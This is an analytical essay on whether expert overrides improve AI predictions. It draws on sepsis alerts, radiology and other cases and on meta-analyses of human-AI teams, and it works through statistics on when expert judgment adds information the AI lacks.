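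An alert like this can mislead a doctor who treats it as a second opinion. If the score rose because she ordered antibiotics, it isn't new evidence that she was right. The doctors who gave GPT-4 their own diagnoses before asking for its analysis ran the same risk.

### Physicians' judgment in the first 15 minutes

The Michigan studies used clinicians' orders to infer what they suspected. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024) instead asked emergency physicians at an American hospital to rate the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100, at 15 and 60 minutes after a critically ill patient arrived. The study covered 2,484 encounters and 59 senior physicians. It excluded trauma patients and those with an obvious diagnosis, such as stroke. Of the patients included, 275 (11%) left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

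The researchers compared the ratings with four standard screening scores, which award points for signs such as fast breathing, and with a regression model fitted to the hospital's own patients. The study did not include Epic's model.

| Predictor, using information from the first 15 minutes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Physician's rating | 0.90 |
| Fitted model | 0.84 |
| Four screening scores | 0.66 to 0.67 |

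The results were similar at 60 minutes, with a median rating of 81 for patients with sepsis and 8 for the others (Morgenstern, 2024, *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*). Morgenstern, an emergency physician who has long been sceptical of such tools, believes the result but lists several weaknesses.

Missing data partly explains why the scores did so badly. At 15 minutes, only 7% of patients had all the measurements needed for one of the screening scores, and 2% had those needed for another. But an alert in a real emergency department would lack the same measurements. The physicians could also see whether a patient looked grey or struggled to finish a sentence, which may never reach the record in a form that software can use.

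The reference standard was the diagnosis at discharge, which may have favoured the physicians. If the first doctor suspects sepsis, later doctors will read that in the notes and may be more likely to record it as the final diagnosis. But Morgenstern thinks the standard made the physicians look less accurate. Ten patients had low ratings but a final diagnosis of sepsis. Most of them may have developed it days later, and all ten received antibiotics in the emergency department anyway.

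Being asked about sepsis may also have prompted some physicians to consider it. These patients were ill enough to go straight to a resuscitation area, where doctors are already looking for life-threatening causes. An alert is more likely to help a patient who seems fairly well on arrival and deteriorates overnight, when nobody is at the bedside, but the study doesn't cover such patients. It also doesn't report whether adding the fitted model to the physician's rating would have improved accuracy.

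### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 Michigan study. It said the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed more. Alerts would also have come later, because a rising score takes longer to reach a higher cut-off. The AUC would not have changed, since it covers every cut-off. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, because even an inaccurate model can help if it flags some patients whom clinicians overlook, although here each one required 38 checks.

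Epic also pointed to results from hospitals that used the alerts. At Prisma Health in South Carolina, a study of about 11,500 patients linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. The study compared patients treated before and after the hospital turned on the alerts, so other changes in care could explain the difference.

Better evidence came from a randomised study in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians, and Epic (2021) reported that the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A pharmacist who sees the alert can prepare the drug or call the doctor, which may save time even if the doctor already suspects sepsis. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that the model's predictions gave clinicians little new information. But Kamran and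 colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

A US government review, AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, found that sepsis alerts in general had no demonstrated effect on adults' care, length of stay or mortality, though it rated the strength of the evidence as low or insufficient.

### The revised model

Epic began developing a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic stopped using billing codes to identify sepsis and adopted an international definition called Sepsis-3. This definition requires signs of a suspected infection together with worsening organ function. The new model combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients'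 records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's cut-off so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases. The "first order" in the table is the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

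| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, predictions before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, predictions before sepsis and the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Patients flagged per sepsis case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Median head start on the first order, when the model was right | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new model outperformed the original at every site. Its AUC barely fell when the evaluation included only predictions made before the clinician's first order, so it no longer depended much on clinicians' suspicions, and some of its alerts could have given them new information.

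The study did not collect clinicians' own predictions, so it cannot show that the model outperformed them. The head start applies only to patients the model flagged correctly, and at this cut-off it missed 40% of cases. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for at most about 42% of all sepsis cases there, and clinicians had to recognise the rest without it.

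The alerts were also live during the study, which could have distorted the results in either direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which Sepsis-3 treats as evidence of infection, so the alert can make the patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case. But if a doctor acts on an alert and stops an infection before it damages any organs, the patient never meets the definition and the alert counts as a false alarm. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated aren't counted as cases either, so the standard also leaves out some of the clinicians' worst mistakes.

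The formal start of sepsis may be a poor target for an alert. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Doctors on a ward don't have the case summarized for them, so they may well act later. But an alert that comes two hours before the patient meets the definition could still be five hours later than these clinicians thought ideal.

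Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of live alerts by studying 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals where the new model ran without showing staff its scores. The hospitals had not retrained the model. Evaluated in the usual way, with one score per stay, it had an AUC of 0.86 and raised about six false alerts for every correct one.

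That method flatters the model, because it uses knowledge of what happened later. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignores any earlier false alarms. For the others, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, and most of those stays lasted only a few hours, which left little time for a false alarm. (In the Kamran study, patients without sepsis stayed much longer, so the difference in time probably worked against the model.)

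Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked each hourly score against whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but in a simulation, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUC to 0.53 because an early false alert could silence a later, correct one.

The hourly figure of 0.62 may understate how well a well-tuned version can perform. At the four systems in the Wong and Currey study, the AUC for individual predictions of sepsis in the next 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85. But staff there would still have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within that time, so a nurse who doubted any particular alert would usually have been right.

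In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new one.

### TREWS and COMPOSER

Wong, Currey and colleagues name several sepsis models with generally higher reported accuracy than Epic's new one. Two of the best known are the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, and COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego. COMPOSER is a neural network that gives no prediction when a patient's data look too different from its training data, which should prevent some false alarms.

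The main evidence for TREWS and COMPOSER comes from patient outcomes after hospitals adopted them. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used TREWS. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied two emergency departments before and after they introduced COMPOSER, and found that the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points.

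Neither study assigned patients to the alert at random. In the TREWS study, clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest for patients with typical symptoms, who are easier to treat, or when the ward was quiet. Clinicians had seen and doubted some of the unconfirmed alerts, but the higher death rate doesn't prove that they were wrong to doubt them. In San Diego, other improvements in care may have contributed to the fall in deaths.

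Of these studies, only the one by Knack and colleagues scored doctors' own predictions and a model's on the same patients. The Michigan studies and the 2026 test at four health systems used doctors' treatment or orders as a stand-in for their judgment. The studies of TREWS, COMPOSER and Epic's alerts at Prisma Health measured outcomes after adoption. A fall in deaths could mean that the alert predicted sepsis better than clinicians did, or only that it made them act sooner on what they already suspected.

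The FDA cleared TREWS, a sepsis alert sold by Bayesian Health, in spring 2026. epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) describes it as designed to flag patients before a clinician becomes concerned, which Epic's original model failed to do. Clinicians still decide whether a patient has sepsis, and the FDA's *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) prohibits hospitals from using the alert as the only factor in that decision.

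## What the cases share and where they differ

Experts' overrides improved the AI's predictions in some of the eight cases and made them worse in others. In the table, "feedback" means the time until an expert could learn whether a decision was right.

| Case | What the expert could change | What the expert knew and the AI did not | Reference standard | Feedback | Result of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
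| Hurricanes | Track and wind speed | Latest satellite and aircraft data, other models | Reconstructed path and strength | 12 hours to 5 days | Mostly worse than the AI on track, level or better on wind speed |
| Daily temperature and rain | Any figure | Local weather, known model faults | Weather stations | 1 to 7 days | Better than single models, no better than the best automated blends |
| Protein structure | The AI's inputs or its answer | Research on the protein | Measured structure | Months | Helped on a few unusual proteins |
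| Chest X-rays | The probability of disease | Patient's history, in half the readings | Panel of specialists | None | Seeing the AI brought no average gain |
| Breast screening | A recall or a "normal" tag | Earlier mammograms | Biopsy and later diagnoses | Weeks if recalled, years if not | Fewer false alarms but lost cancers in London, many false alarms in Germany |
| Lung scans and heart ultrasound | A finding or a measurement | Reason for the scan, extra heartbeats | Specialist review for lungs, nothing firm for hearts | Rare | Helped on lung clots, unknown for hearts |
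| Written cases | The whole diagnosis | Nothing | Known diagnosis | None | No better than the AI alone, often worse |
| Sepsis alert | Whether to act | How the patient looked | Formal criteria or final diagnosis | Hours to days | Ignoring the original alert was usually right |

The evidence in the last column varies in strength. For breast screening in London, lung scans at Northwell Health and the kidney cases given to GPT-5, researchers counted who was right when the expert and the AI disagreed. For hurricanes, they could only compare average errors, which can be worse overall even if some of the overrides were good.

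### Explanations that fit some cases and fail on others

The accuracy gap between expert and AI explains more of the differences in the table than any other factor. The original sepsis alert was weak, and clinicians were right to ignore it. GPT-5 was far more accurate than the doctors it assisted, yet they rejected about half of the suggestions that would have corrected their errors. But the gap does not explain the chest X-ray results, where most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI but still had information that could have improved its answers.

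Experts can improve on an AI's predictions even when they read the same data, because two readers of one image can make different mistakes. The radiologists at Northwell looked at the same lung scans as the AI and were right in almost nine out of ten disagreements. Shared data is still a possible explanation for why experts have little to add elsewhere. It fits the written cases and the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists.

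Contextual information probably gave hurricane forecasters their lead in predicting wind speed 12 hours ahead, and it helped emergency physicians recognise sepsis. But it may have falsely reassured arbitrators in London who compared a woman's new mammograms with earlier ones.

Fast, objective feedback does not seem to be enough to teach experts when to distrust an AI. Weather forecasters get more of it than the other experts in the table, yet city forecasters in 2003 did no better than an average of automated forecasts, and hurricane forecasters still trailed DeepMind's model at predicting storm tracks after a year of using it. Radiologists reading lung scans did well, even though they seldom find out whether they or the AI was right. Forecasters can measure the size of yesterday's error, but that doesn't tell them which clue would have revealed it beforehand.

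Poor local testing explains much of the trouble with the sepsis alert, which hospitals adopted before anyone had independently checked it. It also explains the excess false alarms when a British screening service ran an AI with an old cut-off. It cannot explain the trouble in the chest X-ray case, where the AI had trained on scans from the same hospital system as the test patients. A hospital can learn from testing how good its AI is, but its staff may still judge poorly when to override it.

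Experts may also have goals other than accuracy. Hurricane forecasters want the forecast track to stay steady from one update to the next, and a screening panel may accept a few missed cancers to spare many women a false recall. This explanation doesn't fit the written cases or the chest X-ray experiment, where participants had no patients to protect and some could win money for accurate answers.

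### The 2024 meta-analysis

The accuracy gap also stood out in the best-known review of experiments that predate the current generation of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To calculate Hedges' g for each result, the researchers took the combination's average score and subtracted the average of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. They divided the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary, and made a small correction for sample size. If the standard deviation were 10 points, a g of −0.23 would put the combination 2.3 points below the better of the two.

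| Comparison | Average g | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of human or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |

The figure of −0.54 is the most relevant to overrides because it compares the human-AI combination with the AI alone, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

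One experiment in the review used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Thomas Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

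That may be true, but part of the pattern would appear even if it were not. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, the AI would be right in about 69% of the hotel reviews that only one of them got right, and in about 39% of such cases for birds. Someone who always chose their own answer over the AI's would therefore lose accuracy on the reviews and gain it on the birds, without any skill at judging the AI.

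The average also combines very different experiments. Almost all the variation between results (98%) came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the participants ranged from doctors to paid online workers. The review left out any task that people or AI could do only with the other's help. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In the few tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

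### Critics and a successor

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues objected that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers.

In a reanalysis of the same data, the estimated g was +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with estimates of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Perhaps a plausible explanation persuades people unless they can check how often it misleads them. However, none of the experiments varied feedback alone, so something else about the experiments with feedback may explain the difference. The weather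 cases also give reason not to expect too much from feedback.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) objects that checking whether a human and an AI together beat either one alone gives only a yes-or-no verdict on one set of results, with little idea of why the combination worked or whether it will work again. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) instead tests whether each partner's decisions contain information that the other has not used. By that test, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had information that the AI had not used, although their AI-assisted answers did not show it.

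Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since produced a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new papers come out. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement adds some support to these findings. The larger loss in the new review does not show that people have become worse at using AI, because the plausible ranges overlap and the tasks differ. The loss also shrinks to g = −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. Only 54 experiments allowed a comparison with the better partner, while 451 allowed one with people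 alone, because most researchers still don't score the AI by itself.

In the new review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Other features of those experiments could explain the result, but it fits the chest X-ray study's case for giving each patient to either the radiologist or the AI.

The average has clear exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order after seeing a recommendation from a language model that had started from a standard formula. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the language model with the formula and people with the formula.

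### How selective an expert has to be

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) showed in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that, on yes-or-no questions, the familiar test of whether more than half of the overrides are right also determines whether the expert and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. This holds when the AI is more accurate than the expert and the final answer differs from the AI's only where the expert disagrees with it.

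The test gets harder to pass as the AI's lead grows. Let A be the number of cases that only the expert would get right, and B the number that only the AI would get right. If the expert overrides the AI in a share p of the first group and a share q of the second, then:

change in correct answers = p × A − q × B

The change is positive only if p/q is greater than B/A. The ratio p/q measures the expert's selectivity, which is how much more readily they override the AI when it is wrong than when it is right. When the AI is more accurate than the expert, B/A is above 1, so an expert who overrides the AI in every disagreement (p = q = 1) does harm.

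Campagner and colleagues published counts from seven medical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Study | Doctors' first answers | AI alone | Final answers | Selectivity needed | Selectivity achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
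| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Lesions of the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The final answers were better than those of both the doctors alone and the AI alone in the three studies where the doctors began ahead of the AI, and in none of the others. Doctors assessing bleeding risk were slightly more selective about when they overrode the AI than those assessing colitis. But 61% of their overrides were wrong, compared with 41% for colitis, because the AI they worked with was more accurate.

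In the four studies that the AI led, doctors trusted themselves too much and hardly distinguished between cases where they were right and cases where the AI was. They kept their answer in 85% to 91% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but also in 59% to 84% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, but they do not fit the paper's description of the problem as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

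Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had prepared. These five include all four studies in which the doctors ended up doing worse than the AI. The simulated AI's mistakes may have been harder or easier to spot than those of a real system.

To improve on a much stronger AI, an expert has to be selective about which predictions to change. General judgment rarely makes experts selective enough, but knowing about a specific fault can, as when the European centre's wind forecasts were too low or AlphaFold predicted a bent viral tail fibre.

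An expert needs much less selectivity against a weak AI such as the original sepsis alert, whose warnings were mostly false alarms.

### Fixed rules for combining two readers

A hospital can also decide in advance how to combine the expert with the AI, instead of leaving it to the expert's judgment in each case. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models two such rules for mammograms. Under a rule-out, the AI clears every woman whose score is below a cut-off and a radiologist reads the rest, so a woman is recalled only if both the AI and the radiologist flag her mammogram. Under a rule-in, the AI recalls every woman whose score is above a cut-off, whatever a radiologist would have said.

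How well a rule-out works depends on which cases the AI and the radiologist agree on. In a hypothetical example, each flags 80 of 100 cancers and 100 of 1,000 healthy women.

| How their flags overlap | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated in both groups | 64 | 10 |
| Same cancers, unrelated false alarms | 80 | 10 |
| Unrelated cancers, same false alarms | 64 | 100 |

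A rule-out does best when the readers agree about cancers and disagree about healthy women. A rule-in does best in the opposite case, because one flag is enough for a recall. Mastrianni and colleagues proved this for several standard statistical models, then applied the models to three collections of mammograms.

| Source of mammograms | Radiologist's AUC | AI's AUC | Result of the joint rules |
|---|---|---|---|
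| Emory University, US | 0.85 | 0.79 | A rule-out beat the radiologist when few healthy women were recalled |
| Karolinska, Sweden | 0.85 | 0.91 | A strict rule-out beat both readers over part of the range |
| Radboud University, Netherlands | 0.92 | Much higher | Every rule beat the radiologist, none beat the AI |

In the Swedish data, the rule-out beat both readers only when the AI cleared 80% of healthy women by itself. When it cleared 40% or 20%, the combination generally did worse than the AI alone. A hospital that gives the AI a small role because that seems safer may lose most of the benefit.

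In the Dutch data, where the AI had a large lead, none of the joint strategies that the researchers modelled beat the AI alone. The radiologist may still have had something to contribute, because the researchers tried only a few cut-offs for one radiologist of middling accuracy, and their rules combined the two opinions crudely. A rule that weighed both scores could ignore the radiologist's score whenever it added nothing, so with good enough data it need never do worse than the AI.

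The researchers also assumed that radiologists would judge images as before, but a radiologist who knows that the AI has already removed the easy cases may recall more of the remaining women.

### Conversation and better inputs

Most of the experts in the eight cases received a finished prediction and could accept or change it. People may do better if they can question the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model.

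People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and the pair did better than GPT-4o alone. People also gained 16 points from a weaker model that was right only 39% of the time, and they improved even on questions that the model could not answer by itself.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. These people gained only where the AI was right, and on every question it got wrong, they did worse than people who had no AI. Radiologists seem to have the same difficulty. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test with 60 mammograms in which radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than radiologists with AI on the cancers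 that the AI had missed.

The participants in the conversation study were not specialists, and both models are now old. People could help a stronger model on fewer questions. Some of the gain may also have come from people explaining a question better than the researchers' standard prompt did, which would mean they improved the AI's input rather than corrected its answer.

Experts can help a lot by improving the inputs a model receives. Much of the successful human help at CASP came from doing this for AlphaFold. In a study of chest imaging described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a language model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images to it in words. When readers judged the model's suggestions instead, better-written reasons made them less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong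 ones.

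## Do failed overrides show that the AI is epistemically efficient?

An AI is epistemically efficient relative to a group of people only if they cannot predict its errors at all. Failed overrides show only that experts make the predictions worse when they replace the AI's answers with their own. The experts may still know something the AI has missed, and using that knowledge more cautiously or selectively might improve the predictions.

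### The best weight for the expert's opinion

Suppose an AI and an expert both estimate a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. Let e be the AI's error (the truth minus the AI's prediction) and d the expert's disagreement (the expert's estimate minus the AI's). Assume that both average zero over many cases. A blend moves the AI's prediction a fraction w of the way toward the expert's:

blend = AI's prediction + w × d

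The blend's error is e − w × d. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, is:

Var(e) − 2w × Cov(e, d) + w² × Var(d)

The variance, Var, measures how large the errors or disagreements typically are. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the expert tends to disagree with the AI in the right direction. The mean squared error is lowest when the weight is:

w* = Cov(e, d) / Var(d)

Replacing the AI's answer with the expert's means setting w to 1, which makes the predictions worse whenever w* is below one half. But the AI is efficient only if w* is zero. If w* is 0.3, for example, overrides make the predictions worse even though the AI's errors are partly predictable. The table shows the calculation for Var(e) = Var(d) = 100 and Cov(e, d) = 30.

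| Weight on the expert | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 100 |
| 0.3 (best blend) | 91 |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 95 |
| 0.6 | 100 |
| 1 (expert alone) | 140 |

This expert makes the predictions much worse by overriding the AI, but would improve them by making the same changes at 30% of their size. The typical error, which is the square root of the figures in the table, would fall only from 10 to about 9.5. An AI can therefore fall short of efficiency even when experts could improve its predictions only slightly.

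A w* calculated from past cases will almost never be exactly zero, even if the AI is efficient. With variances like these and 59 independent cases, w* would be more than 0.26 away from zero about one time in 20, even if the expert's disagreements were unrelated to the AI's errors. The Atlantic had 59 five-day hurricane forecasts in 2025, and those were not independent. Researchers therefore need to estimate w* on one set of cases and test it on another.

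A true w* of zero doesn't prove efficiency either. A forecaster's disagreements might be in the right direction all winter and equally wrong all summer. The best weight over the whole year would then be zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could improve the winter forecasts.

### A useful group of overrides in the invented example

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no answers. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the expert's 60 overrides lowered accuracy from 90% to 89%. Suppose 15 of those overrides were for patients with a metal implant, which hides part of the image and causes the AI to make errors.

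| Overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an implant | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| Other patients | 13 | 32 | −19 |
| All | 25 | 35 | −10 |

If the hospital accepted the expert's changes only for patients with an implant, 909 answers would be correct, raising accuracy to 90.9%. The AI was making a predictable error, but the poor average for all 60 overrides hid it.

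The expert could recognise the AI's mistakes in patients with implants, but she evidently didn't know that only those overrides were reliable, or she would not have made the other 45. The hospital needed its records to tell when her judgment was worth following.

Searching records for such groups can also produce false discoveries. If overrides for patients with implants were no better than a coin toss, there would still be about a 2% chance that at least 12 of 15 were right. An analyst who tried 50 characteristics, each covering 15 overrides, should expect to find about one group this good by luck. The implant rule would be credible if the analyst had a reason to suspect implants beforehand, or if it also worked on the next 1,000 patients.

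### Radiologists' input to a brain tumour model

Real experts can also use an AI's advice poorly while knowing something that would improve the advice. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities on the same patients. Doctors often inject a contrast agent that makes some brain tumours light up on a scan. Eleven experienced radiologists and an AI model predicted whether a tumour would light up, using scans taken without the agent.

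Each radiologist read 100 cases alone, then again with the model's predictions. The researchers also had the model give the final answer, using a formula to combine its output with the radiologist's answer and stated confidence. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Final answer from | Balanced accuracy | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 | 0.658 to 0.739 |
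| Radiologist helped by the model | 0.743 | 0.711 to 0.775 |
| Model alone | 0.824 | 0.774 to 0.874 |
| Model with the radiologist's input | 0.841 | 0.791 to 0.891 |

The radiologists did better with the model's help, but they would have done much better still by accepting its predictions unchanged. Even so, their opinions seem to have improved the model's answers, mainly by reducing false alarms. Specificity rose from 72.7% to 77.9%, while sensitivity fell from 92.0% to 91.0%.

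The model's gain of 1.7 points could be due to chance, since the two ranges overlap almost completely. The overlap doesn't rule out a real gain, because both figures come from the same cases. A proper test would look only at the cases where the formula changed the model's answer, but Ruffle and colleagues don't seem to report one. The model's published ranges also all extend exactly 0.05 in each direction, for both sensitivity and specificity, which is unlikely if the researchers calculated each from the data.

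On the other hand, Ruffle and colleagues tuned the formula on some readings and tested it on others, and the gain persisted when they repeated this with different random splits. The result is plausibly an example of unused expert knowledge, but the evidence for this is not secure.

### Patients whom an algorithm cannot tell apart

Another way to look for knowledge that an algorithm doesn't use is to test whether doctors can tell apart patients that the algorithm can't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) did this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* with 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple points system based on nine facts about each patient, including blood pressure and pulse.

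The study treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. By this standard, the doctors' decisions were 55% accurate. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been 60% accurate, with almost the same sensitivity (98% against 99%).

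The researchers then paired patients who had the same values for all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, a swap should remove errors about as often as it adds them.

A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different outcomes and the doctors treated them differently. This was true of 44 of the first 1,000 pairs. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent the other home. In the other two, they had done the reverse. Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided result, so the doctors were apparently using information the score left out. They may have considered whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

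But the doctors' decisions may have influenced the outcomes. An admitted patient might get an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome, while a similar patient sent home recovers without one. That would make the doctors look more perceptive than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure and the study counted patients who came back to the hospital.

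Researchers could run the same test on any AI by pairing cases for which it made the same prediction. If experts could tell the paired cases apart, the AI would not be efficient relative to them. If they could not, the AI might be efficient, or the test might have had too few informative pairs to detect a difference.

### When eight X-ray algorithms agree

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extended this idea from identical patients to groups within which every algorithm in a set has little or no ability to predict the outcome. The paper applied it to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading algorithms from a public competition. For 148 patients, all eight algorithms reported a partly or fully collapsed lung. According to the majority of a five-radiologist panel, 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not.

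Three other radiologists had read the same images. The table converts their published accuracy rates into numbers of patients.

| Radiologist | False alarms rejected (of 42) | True cases rejected (of 106) | Effect on correct answers of using the radiologist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Second | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| Third | 8 | 7 | +1 |

All three radiologists were more likely to reject a false alarm than a true case, so they saw something that the algorithms' answers did not reflect. Yet replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would have hardly improved the results for two of the three, and would have made them worse for the other.

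The radiologists' opinions are more useful as evidence than as replacements for the algorithms' predictions. In this group, the chance of a collapsed lung was 72% overall, 79% if the first radiologist agreed with the algorithms, and 49% if she disagreed. A hospital might reasonably order another test when the radiologist disagrees.

The comparison used the algorithms' yes-or-no answers. If their underlying scores differed among the 148 patients, a higher cut-off might have removed some of the same false alarms without a radiologist. The results for two other lung conditions were similar, and the remaining two conditions had too few cases to tell.

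Alur and colleagues found the same pattern with non-specialists. Participants looked at photographs of groups that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. An algorithm was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best set of participants. But among photographs for which the algorithm made similar predictions, people's guesses still helped predict which groups had succeeded. The algorithm used 33 recorded features, such as the size of the group, while people saw the whole photograph.

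### Information that does not change a decision

An expert's extra information may improve a probability estimate without changing what anyone should do. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that tests like those Alur and colleagues designed can therefore overstate the benefit of having a person review the AI's answers.

The first radiologist's opinions on collapsed lungs show why. The best decision depends on whether the probability is above a cut-off, and the cut-off depends on how bad each type of error is.

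| Relative harm of errors | Cut-off for treating | Decision at 72% | If the radiologist agrees (79%) | If she disagrees (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 50% | Treat | Treat | Don't treat |
| Missed case five times as bad | 17% | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| False alarm five times as bad | 83% | Don't treat | Don't treat | Don't treat |

Her opinion changes the decision only in the first of these three cases. More generally, it matters if the cut-off is between 49% and 79%, which means a false alarm is at least about as bad as a missed case but less than four times as bad.

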